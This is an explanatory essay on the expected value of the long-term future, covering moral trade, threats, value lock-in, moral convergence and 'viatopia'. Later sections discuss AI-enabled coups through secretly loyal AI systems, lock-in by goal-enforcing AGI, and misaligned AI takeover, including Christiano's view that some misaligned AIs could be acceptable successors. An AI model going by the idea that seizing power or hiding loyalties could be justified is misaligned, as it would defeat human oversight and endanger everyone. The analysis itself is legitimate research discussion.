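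Assadi doesn't assign probabilities to the conditions. Someone who gave each condition an even chance, given that the earlier ones had failed, would get a lower limit of 12.5%. The limit falls below 1% for someone who is more than 99% confident in any one condition, or about 80% confident in each of the three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Advanced AI could make people more confident, since machines that don't age and can check their goals against stored copies might enforce an agreement for a very long time. But Assadi warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside world to challenge it.

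Even if competition left nothing of value, a 12.5% chance of it would lower the overall average by only an eighth, for example from 8% to 7%. Competition can be the main reason for a low F only if it is likely as well as destructive. At a 90% chance, the same 8% would fall to 0.8%.

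## How much value could compromise recover?

People with different values can avoid such a contest by making a deal, and this possibility is the main reason Will MacAskill's estimate is well above zero. He and Moorhouse doubt that most people will end up wanting what is best. Suppose only one person in a thousand does, and everyone uses an equal share of resources as they please. On a linear view, the future then realizes about a thousandth of its attainable value, plus whatever good the others happen to do. A deal could get that small group far more than a thousandth of that value. In a summary of the essay on compromise, MacAskill wrote that partial moral agreement plus trade is enough to put the expected value of the future "comfortably above 1%". He called it a big caveat that this claim leaves out the risk of astronomical suffering.

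### Trades that suit both sides

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives little to charity. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and he will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important.

People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still make sense to both of them if they are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each expects the two donations to have the same effect as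 a net $500 for their own side. Oxfam is still the better choice if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to the campaign.

Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as large as those from ordinary trade, partly because it requires more trust. Victoria can ask Paul whether he still avoids meat, but neither can be sure he wouldn't have given it up anyway. People might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

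Tomasik gives an example in which deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner decides what happens to wild ecosystems. The deep ecologists want to preserve these ecosystems, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of racing is 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that bigger animals don't depend on. If both sides value this outcome at about 60, they both do better than by racing.

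The bargain works because each side can have what it wants most without taking much from the other. It wouldn't appeal to someone with increasing returns to resources. If the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, half of all matter would produce only a quarter of the possible value, and a 50% chance of getting all the matter would be worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare.

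Two equally strong sides can at most double their expected value by trading, from 50 to 100. A small minority can gain much more. In a deal that Forethought describes, the majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, and both get almost everything they want.

Suppose the minority is one person in a million, and everyone starts with an equal claim on every galaxy. With 20 billion galaxies, the minority's claims add up to 20,000 galaxies. Its share of the Milky Way is a few hundred thousand solar systems, which it can offer to the majority in exchange for the rest of the universe. If the majority accepts, the minority's holdings grow almost a millionfold, and the majority gives up only galaxies it doesn't want. The majority could demand more in exchange, though, by pretending to want those galaxies.

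Other differences can support trade. An impatient person can sell claims on the distant future to a patient one, and a cautious person can sell a claim to a galaxy that aliens may already occupy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make contracts more reliable and negotiation very easy. That would solve many trust problems, but people still couldn't tell from a contract what someone would have done without it.

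### When both sides want the same galaxies

The cosmic deal fails if the majority wants the distant galaxies too. When two groups both have linear preferences, one can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. Both groups can still benefit if some use of resources serves them both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

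Suppose a group holds a share s of the resources, and a compromise puts all the resources to a shared use worth a fraction h of that group's ideal use. The group then gets h/s times what it would have had without the deal. If two groups hold half the resources each, a group gains only if its h is above one half, and it can at most double what it gets. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such shared uses are unlikely, because the best use on each view is probably very specific. Similar views may be harder to reconcile than very different ones. For example, two people who care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

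Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that this argument treats the total as fixed. One civilization could specialize in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Trade would then benefit both, because every year of delay puts more of the universe out of reach. They could also sell each other better ways of using their resources. These gains would increase the total without changing anyone's share of it. If trade in technology raised usable resources from 80% of the feasible maximum to 100%, a group with a tenth of them would go from 8% of attainable value to 10%. This gain is far smaller than the minority's gain in the cosmic deal.

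So if the correct view is linear, the value compromise could recover depends heavily on how much that view's supporters own compared with everyone else who has linear preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess roughly that if 1 in N people are altruistic, then about 10 in N people with roughly linear preferences of any kind are altruists.

They don't derive the guess, but it is easy to see what it requires. If every altruist has linear preferences, and L is the proportion of all people who do, then

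altruists' share of the linear group = (1/N) / L

This equals 10/N when L is one tenth, so the guess implies that one in ten people will want ever more resources for some purpose. N can't be below 10, because altruists would then outnumber the group they belong to.

Turning this share into a fraction of attainable value also requires assuming that everyone has equal power and that people without linear preferences trade away nearly all their claims for little in return. The people with linear preferences are then assumed to divide the universe in proportion to their numbers. The calculation further assumes that all the altruists hold the correct view and use their resources perfectly, that nobody else creates anything of value, and that nobody carries out threats.

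| N | Fraction without trade (1/N) | With trade, if a tenth of people have linear preferences (10/N) | With trade, if half do (2/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |

MacAskill's 5% to 10% corresponds to one altruist in every 100 to 200 people, though he doesn't say he reached it this way. Altruists also disagree with one another. If only one in five held the correct view, every figure in the table would be a fifth as large, and it would take one altruist in every 20 to 40 people to give the same range.

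The guess depends on cosmic ambitions being unusual and on altruists being more likely than others to have them. That seems true today. But if long reflection or great wealth gave everyone linear preferences, L would be 1 and trade would add nothing to the altruists' share.

### Does wealth make people generous?

Great wealth might also turn more people into altruists. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent the idea with the function

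U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on others, and each extra unit of x adds less than the one before. Take f(x) = 100,000 × ln(x), with spending in dollars. The benefit of another dollar spent on oneself is then 100,000/x, which falls to 1 when x reaches $100,000. After that, every dollar does more good, by the person's own standards, if it goes to others. Someone with $50,000 gives nothing, someone with $1 million gives 90%, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.99%.

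Real billionaires behave quite differently. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at an assumed return of 5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that they give away $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, based partly on what everyone with over $30 million gives. The 6% may understate billionaires' generosity, because they reinvest most of their income and could donate it later. They give perhaps 20% to 50% of the money they don't save. The figures are still weak evidence that making people much richer won't make them give away nearly everything.

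Selfish wants don't have to reach a point of satisfaction either. A person could consistently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want as many copies of themselves as possible, more shrines to their own image, or bigger works of art than a rival has. Ideological goals can be just as hard to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most resources will probably go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, and that these may have nothing to do with altruism. They expect altruism's share of spending to grow, but see no strong reason to expect it to make up most of the total.

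If greater wealth mainly leads more people to want to collect galaxies, trade becomes less useful to altruists. When N is 100, altruists' share falls from 10% to 2% as the proportion of people with linear preferences rises from a tenth to a half.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is more optimistic about people who are mostly selfish. It describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Each person's preferences are linear in the amount of both goods, but they value their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good and place no value on other people's simulations.

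Acting alone, they each build simulations. If they all switch to happy civilizations, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations, worth 1,000, and gets a million galaxies of happy civilizations, worth 1 each, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards. Such a deal can benefit everyone whenever the number of people taking part is larger than the ratio between the two values. How selfish people are then matters less, as long as nearly everyone cares at least a little about the same thing.

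Each person, however, would do even better by keeping their own simulations while everyone else switched. Forethought modelled a contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign. With 1,000 people who value the shared good at 1% of their own simulations, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001%, it almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would pay $1 for $900 worth of benefits. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods most of them value.

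Taxes can't guarantee that the shared good is worth much. People might agree on enormous nature reserves, or on punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. Even if everyone joined in, the future would realize only 10% of its attainable value if the shared good were a tenth as valuable as the best use of the same resources. People may also give a fixed proportion of their wealth to moral causes however much good each dollar does, as many seem to now, in which case coordination wouldn't increase their giving.

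### What executed threats would cost

A party to a bargain can also gain by threatening to do something the other side hates. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over some of his resources. Bob then either loses resources to uses he considers worthless or refuses and risks the animals suffering. Either way, he may think the world would have been better without her. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with the correct values would be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried out a threat.

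Executed threats could do much more damage. Let t be the share of resources that goes to executed threats, w the weight of bads relative to goods, and v the average value of everything else. If the threats produce as much harm as possible,

value = (1 − t) × v − w × t

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case where threats take up 1% of resources. If the rest of the future is perfect and goods and bads count equally, the future's total value falls by 2 percentage points. One point is lost because those resources produce nothing good, and the other because they produce something bad. If bads count a hundred times as much as goods, the total is below zero.

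Those figures are for an otherwise perfect future. A future that would otherwise realize only 8% of its attainable value would have much less good to offset the harm.

| Weight of bads | Perfect future with 1% of resources in threats | Future otherwise worth 0.08 with 1% in threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.92 |

The threats would halve the value of the less impressive future at a weight of 4, the low end of MacAskill's tentative range, and make it worse than extinction at a weight of 10, the high end. The 1% is only an illustration. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats closely, and there is little public writing on the subject. They doubt that the law offers an easy solution. Existing laws forbid many kinds of extortion, but it may be very hard to define every threat that would destroy value, and in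 terms that groups with different values would all accept.

"Convergence and Compromise" assumes that some people hold the correct moral view and can bargain with the rest. It concludes that whether trade would then lead to a mostly-great future depends on which moral view is correct and on whether anyone carries out threats.

| Correct moral view | If threats take a small but meaningful share of resources | If nobody carries out such threats |
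|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads summed jointly, bads not much weightier | Likely | Yes |
| Bounded, summed jointly, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Yes |
| Bounded, summed separately, with a similar limit on bads | Unlikely; worth zero at most | Yes |
| Bounded, summed separately, with no limit on bads or a much lower one | Unlikely; probably worse than extinction | Yes |
| Linear, bads not much weightier | Uncertain; plausible if the view is unusually compatible with others | Generally no |
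| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Generally no |

The last column seems to overstate the prospects on views that sum goods and bads separately, with low ceilings. On those views, one solar system full of misery can rule out a mostly-great future, even if nobody has made any threats.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend setting aside a small part of the universe for views that are easy to satisfy. This would sacrifice almost no value according to the linear views and could almost fully satisfy several others.

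### Who bargains, and when

People with the correct view can gain from trade only if they have something to trade. Suppose again that one person in a hundred is an altruist with the correct view, and one in ten has linear preferences. If power is spread evenly, trade gives the altruists about 10% of the universe. If one person picked at random rules everything and trades with nobody, there is a 1% chance that the ruler is one of these altruists, so the altruists' expected share is only 1%. It would be even lower if altruists were less likely than others to seize power.

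Goldstein and Salib doubt that early concentrations of wealth would last. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners tend to sell to whoever can make the best use of a resource, and governments can break up companies that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. These examples are less reassuring if an owner wants galaxies for their own sake and so has little reason to sell. And no government could break up the holdings of a ruler who had all the power.

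Spreading power widely creates a different risk, because a majority might ban the things a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people have little use for these drugs, but a minority values them highly, and they are arguably not very harmful to society. Goldstein and Salib reply that democracies give minorities rights and provide places to negotiate. But many of the countries that ban these drugs are democracies that strongly protect individual rights. A future majority could likewise forbid strange kinds of minds, even if those minds would have the best lives.

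The timing of a bargain can matter as much as who takes part. Suppose Ann values a comfortable solar system at 100 and the rest of the universe at only 1, while Ben values the rest of the universe at 100. For both, the value of the rest of the universe is linear in how much of it they get. They use Nash bargaining, which picks the deal with the largest product of their gains over having no deal.

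If they bargain before either of them owns anything, and Ann gets her solar system plus a share s of the rest, the product is

(100 + s) × 100(1 − s)

This is largest when s is 0, so Ben gets all the rest. If they wait until Ann already has her solar system, she gains only s from a deal, and the product becomes

s × 100(1 − s)

The best split is now half each. Ann's values haven't changed, but Ben has lost half the universe by waiting, because he no longer has anything she badly wants.

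Distance is another reason to bargain early. Tomasik calculates that signals from representatives across the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, would take up to 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, and the decisions would take as long to travel back. It would then be very hard to check whether representatives in distant galaxies were keeping their promises. He thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave. But such a deal would have to hold for billions of years, and he doubts that AI systems that keep learning could preserve the agreed goals for that long.

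## What if power or values are fixed early?

One answer to Tomasik's doubt is to keep a copy of the original AI and check its successors against it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this idea in *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental work people can. If these writers are right, whoever holds power soon after AGI arrives could determine much about the next billion years.

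Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that an event locks in a feature of the future if it greatly reduces uncertainty about how that feature will turn out. The feature itself can keep changing. For instance, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its form of government could change many times, but its victory could still have made some distant futures much more likely than others. There is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence.

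### How a goal could outlast its makers

Past rulers had little control over the distant future because they died, and their successors had different values and reinterpreted their instructions. Forethought describes how a government that dominated the world could use AGI to overcome these limits. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution, however complicated, and give it the goal of enforcing that constitution. It would then put the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or build every military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places in case of accidents, and could reload the original to check that the working AIs still had the same goal as they learned and changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution.

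Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify what the other's military AIs would obey. They would need to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill thinks future research could make possible.

The method preserves the original AGI's mistakes along with its goal. If the AGI would apply the constitution absurdly in a situation its makers never imagined, every later check against the original would confirm the absurd reading.

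A ruler could also stay in power beyond a natural lifespan. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a ruler might not need the police, since most new citizens would probably be AIs, which the regime could design to approve of it. Values could also become fixed in free societies. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might unintentionally end it. People could also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to be certain of a doctrine regardless of the evidence, and to keep wanting that certainty.

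A regime with all these tools would still have to survive shocks. New inventions have often upset old regimes, but eventually a civilization will have discovered almost everything there is to discover. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid blunders. Conquest would stop being a threat if one power ruled the world, or if defenders had a lasting advantage.

In the second case, the first claims on space could be permanent. A "finders keepers" rule would favour the most powerful groups at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so the claims could come soon after AI starts to speed up industry.

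Power that is secure for only a few years might also grow into permanent power. The leaders of a world government might be confident of lasting 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, a regime could pass the point of no return long before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent, and he thinks this may already be possible.

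### How likely is early lock-in?

MacAskill considers it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have lock-in effects, though he doesn't give a probability. He also expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

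A one-third fall in variance is consistent with different chances of lock-in. It could come from a one-in-three chance that events settle the future's value completely, with no change otherwise, or from events that are certain to happen but narrow the possibilities only a little. In the second case, the standard deviation would need to fall by only about 18%, because variance is its square.

The small share of the fall that MacAskill attributes to extinction and AI takeover fits his belief that surviving futures differ enormously in value. Forethought's illustrative figures are 80% for survival and 10% for F. If one surviving future in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, finding out whether civilization survives reduces the variance by only about 2%, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which surviving future we get. If every surviving future were instead worth exactly 0.1,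 finding out whether civilization survives would remove all the uncertainty.

His case for expecting lock-in soon starts with the arrival of AGI. In 2025 Forethought cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If AI then rapidly improves itself, a small lead could become decisive. Leaders facing new weapons and ideologies would have reasons to set up surveillance, at least temporarily, and longer lives would give them more to gain from keeping power. They may also feel it would be reckless not to entrench good values when a fascist regime could come later.

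Rulers have often tried to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But these attempts often fail. Pol Pot set out to purify Cambodia in the 1970s and lost power within a few years, when Vietnam invaded. MacAskill's argument holds only if technology removes the usual causes of failure, and does so for whoever is in power before it helps their rivals.

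### Would a ruler with superintelligent advice find the good?

Early lock-in would be much less worrying if the people in charge then did what was best. A surprising number of readers of early drafts told MacAskill and Moorhouse that even a global dictator would probably do so.

These readers have a reasonable case. Much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and superintelligent advisers could tell them who was right. Advisers could also point out errors of reasoning and might settle questions that have defeated human philosophers. Nick Bostrom has suggested that humans are only barely capable of philosophy. A ruler who already had every imaginable luxury would give up little by taking the advice. Past changes look encouraging too, since most societies have turned against slavery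 and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most rulers would want this kind of advice. In Forethought's essay on convergence, they distinguish between wanting particular things that happen to be good and wanting to do whatever is good. Someone who fights poverty out of concern for the poor may not want to hear that something else matters more. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to put it into practice. Similarly, someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after many years of moral reflection they would spend the money on strangers, but few people would put the present back for that reason.

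Good arguments might not persuade a ruler either. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought might mean nothing to them now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Present agreement is weak evidence for future agreement, partly because it concerns goods that are useful for almost any purpose, and partly because some of it comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler of the world or a settler in a distant galaxy would face no such pressure.

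People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. If reflection were a random walk, the typical distance between two people would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a million times as much reflection would take them a thousand times as far apart. The analogy assumes nothing draws the walkers towards the same place, but optimists about convergence expect ethics to be like mathematics, where people who think for longer usually agree more.

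We can't be sure that moral progress, which would be evidence for this, has happened. History shaped the values we judge it by, so it would probably look like progress to us wherever it had led. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic. They also note that progress looks less steady on some moral views. For example, if American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian might count the absence of those additional people as an enormous loss.

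Even real progress may not continue. Many wronged groups won better treatment by campaigning for it. Chickens can't campaign, and digital minds might not if their makers designed them never to complain.

### Does it matter whether morality is objective?

If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, as moral realism holds, agreement is more likely, but people may still avoid learning those truths or ignore them. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can believe that something is wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. If that is possible, the bigger worry is that people will learn the moral truths and ignore them. Otherwise, it is that they will avoid learning them. MacAskill and Moorhouse see both reactions in how people respond to arguments that they should give more to charity.

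Without such truths, the best hope for agreement is that people would want the same things after ideal reflection. That would require them to reflect in the same way. Each person would have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions against a simpler theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to let reflection change what they want now. If there is no objectively correct way to make these choices, different people have little reason to make the same ones.

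A simple formula combines the two possibilities:

chance of convergence = r × b × m + (1 − r) × a

Here r is the chance that realism is true, b is the chance that most people with power would then find the right view, and m is the chance that they would act on it. The variable a is the chance that, if realism is false, most people with power would converge on the view the evaluator would reach on reflection, and act on it.

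MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give numbers, but with illustrative values of 50% for r, 80% for b, 20% for m and 2% for a, the chance of convergence is 9%. Becoming certain of realism raises it only to 16%, while keeping r at 50% and raising m to 50% raises it to 21%. So whether people would act on a moral discovery can matter more than whether there is one to make. If there is a single ruler, b and m describe only that person, and m may be especially low for someone who fought hard for absolute power.

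### Is human rule better than AI rule?

MacAskill doesn't break down his 5% to 10% estimate by who is in charge, but he thinks rule by one person or a small group would probably be worse than broad human control. Forethought points out that the people most likely to become dictators tend to be more narcissistic, manipulative, psychopathic and sadistic than average. They might torture their enemies for entertainment. They could also avoid anyone who disagreed with them, and the world would lose the gains from trade between different moral views. A dictator could still reflect carefully or give up power, so a dictatorship wouldn't immediately determine how the future goes.

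AI could make such a takeover easier. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have analysed the risk, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarizes their work. Today a coup needs many people's cooperation. A leader whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could do without it, and so could someone who had built a secret loyalty into systems that other people trusted. A small group might also have exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

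In 2018, Christiano guessed that a misaligned AI flourishing on its own terms could create enough value to make up for 25% of the expected value people lose by building it. He was very unsure, and said that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If the future would have been worth 0.1 under an aligned AI, and a misaligned AI would otherwise cause all of that value to be lost, his guess implies that the future under the misaligned AI would be worth about 0.025. That is well above Forethought's margin for non-survival, so such a takeover would count as survival and would lower F.

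The 25% is an average, and individual AIs could be much better or worse. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth more than 90% of what an aligned AI is worth. If one misaligned AI in four were a perfect successor and the others were worthless, the average would still be 25%. Because AIs could differ this much, he considered it very important to work out which ones would be good successors.

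He criticized people who assume we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. They tend to think of AIs as children, but he found it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some strange version of profit. He also distinguished whether an AI deserves kind treatment from whether it would do anything worthwhile with a galaxy, since sympathy for AIs can blur the two questions and the first might be true without the second.

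He disagreed just as much with people who think no misaligned AI could be a good successor. He argued partly from the golden rule. If we would want an alien civilization to consider our interests, perhaps we should consider those of minds very different from ours. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* guesses that much of the pessimism comes from the stereotype of an AI that only wants to make paperclips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment that he thinks it makes sense to keep misaligned AI from controlling resources even on a utilitarian view that gives full weight to vast numbers of future lives, but he didn't set out his case there.

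The disagreement depends partly on who would converge. Perhaps nearly any intelligent being would come to see what is good and act on it, perhaps only humans would, or perhaps there would be no convergence at all. Human rule succeeds in the first two cases and AI rule only in the first. If success is worth 1 and failure 0,

value of AI rule ÷ value of human rule = P(all converge) ÷ [P(all converge) + P(only humans converge)]

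This ratio is 25% if convergence among humans alone is three times as likely as convergence among all intelligent beings. Christiano didn't derive his guess this way, but the formula shows what someone who accepts the guess might believe. Someone who expects any wise mind to discover the moral truth and act on it shouldn't think AI rule is much worse than human rule, and anyone who expects no convergence even among humans should think that most human rulers would waste the future too.

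Such a person might even prefer AI rule to a human dictatorship. Companies train AIs to be honest and considerate, while a human who seizes the world has probably succeeded by being neither. An AI is also less likely to be cruel out of spite, which matters because a 5% chance of a future worth −1 would cancel out the value of a dictatorship otherwise worth 0.05. But an AI that seizes power has already shown that its training failed in an important way. It could also cause vast suffering out of indifference, for instance by building workers that feel pain because pain makes them work better.

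MacAskill points out an inconsistency in many people's views. They are sure that AI rule would be worse than human rule, but they think it is hopeless to predict whether American or Chinese dominance would be better in the long run. Both comparisons are about which kind of civilization would do more good, so anyone who makes the first needs a reason for refusing to make the second.

### Waiting before deciding

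If nobody yet knows what the best future is, it may be wise to put off permanent decisions. MacAskill and Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill proposed a broader idea in *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026). A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible version of it.

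He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them little guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make the world safer. A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people eventually want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures open and help better arguments win.

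The version of MacAskill's (2026) *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* posted for discussion defines viatopia more exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This threshold is 0.5 on the scale, five to ten times his estimate for surviving futures in general. A society certain to end up at exactly 0.5 would qualify, although it would never reach a near-best future. So would a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction, although it would face a high risk of catastrophe. For people who reject numerical values, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which would rule out both of these societies.

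David Mathers objected to MacAskill's post by asking why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. A good reply is that viatopia depends mostly on goods that are useful for many purposes, and people already agree about those. That agreement is weak evidence about whether they will share final goals, but it may be enough for the next step.

Wei Dai's objection is harder to answer. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society that wants the best arguments to win must first decide how to recognize them. He doubts that most people have the ability, or a good enough philosophical tradition, to reflect well on their values, and he thinks AI could make things worse. He suspects that a solution requires a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy should work, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

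Another reader, Simon, suggested that markets could produce a good outcome if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that an efficient market can still produce a terrible result, such as a great outcome for one person and misery for 8 billion. Economic theory implies that markets can reach the best outcome only after a possibly radical redistribution of wealth. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential.

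The main benefit of waiting is that people can still correct their mistakes. Christiano preferred an aligned AI even to a misaligned one that would probably be a good successor, because an aligned AI would give people longer to think before handing anything over. Waiting would shrink the reachable universe only slightly. If civilization could otherwise reach galaxies up to 15 billion light years away, and each year of delay reduced that distance by one light year, a thousand-year delay would reduce the reachable volume by about one part in 5 million.

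Waiting is risky because, in the meantime, someone might seize power, a catastrophe might happen, or competition might slowly change what people care about. Suppose that deciding immediately would give a future worth 0.08, that each year of waiting carries a fixed risk of losing everything, and that a successful wait leads to a better future. The table gives the longest wait that is worth the risk.

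| Yearly risk | If waiting leads to a future worth 0.5 | If waiting leads to a future worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 2 years |
| 1% | 180 years | 22 years |
| 0.1% | 1,800 years | 220 years |

A long reflection lasting thousands of years would therefore need an extremely safe world, even if it worked very well. MacAskill now thinks the reflection may not have to take long, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. Shortening it reduces the total risk from catastrophes and coups that are equally likely each year. It helps less if the risk comes from the thinking itself, such as from persuasive but mistaken ideas that spread faster as more minds consider them.

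Waiting also requires a way to stop others from deciding first. Forethought suggests delaying large-scale claims on space, perhaps through a treaty clause that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. It also suggests giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. That might be far too long during rapid AI progress, so MacAskill proposes that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. The countries that set up Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, which made it easier for some of them to join. They started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and these took effect four years later. However, an expiry date may not stop leaders from reaching escape velocity by using their first term to secure a second.

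Slowing AI would postpone many decisions at once, but a country that slows down may fear that its rival won't. One solution is for a single country or alliance to get so far ahead that it can pause without being overtaken. Such a lead makes it more likely that one group ends up with all the power, so MacAskill favours this plan only if many companies or countries share control. He also thinks China might let the United States lead in return for credible promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. China would then be guaranteed a fairly good outcome, instead of risking that the United States wins the race and dismantles the Chinese government. Sharing would suit the United States too, since a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it. He admits that many of his proposals may be mistaken or even harmful.

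A society that keeps its options open still has to fix something, because it must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an April 2026 interview, MacAskill compares this to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. But the choice of process could settle much of the outcome. The interview leaves open how widely to spread power, and how to divide it between humans, AIs and future generations. If every digital mind had a vote, for example, whoever could afford to make the most copies might win every election.

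## Can such estimates be disciplined?

Weather forecasters can test themselves by checking whether it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can test MacAskill's 5% to 10% this way, because there is only one future and it would take something like a billion years to see how it went. The top of the scale is even harder to test, since it would take tens of thousands of similar forecasts to show that someone's 99.99th percentile is in the right place.

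Even someone who knew exactly how the future would go would need a standard to judge it by. MacAskill often writes of the "correct" moral view, and suggests that readers who don't believe there is one substitute the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. Nobody has completed such a process, so an estimate of Flourishing (F) includes a guess about what the evaluator would come to value.

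People can still check whether an estimate is consistent and which assumptions affect it most. The first thing to check is what kind of average the estimate is.

### The average and the typical future

Take someone who thinks a surviving future has a 7% chance of being worth 0.95 and is otherwise worth 0.01. For that person,

F = 0.07 × 0.95 + 0.93 × 0.01 = 0.0665 + 0.0093 ≈ 0.076

This mean is near 8%, well inside MacAskill's range. The median, the middle value when futures are ranked from worst to best, is only 1%. So the same person could honestly say "about 1%" when asked how good the future will probably be and "about 8%" when asked for its expected value.

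Nearly 90% of the mean comes from the 7% chance of a near-best future. Cutting that chance to 3% would halve the mean without changing the median. Doubling the value of the ordinary futures to 0.02 would double the median but add less than one percentage point to the mean. This is a problem because most of the available evidence is about ordinary societies and so hardly affects F.

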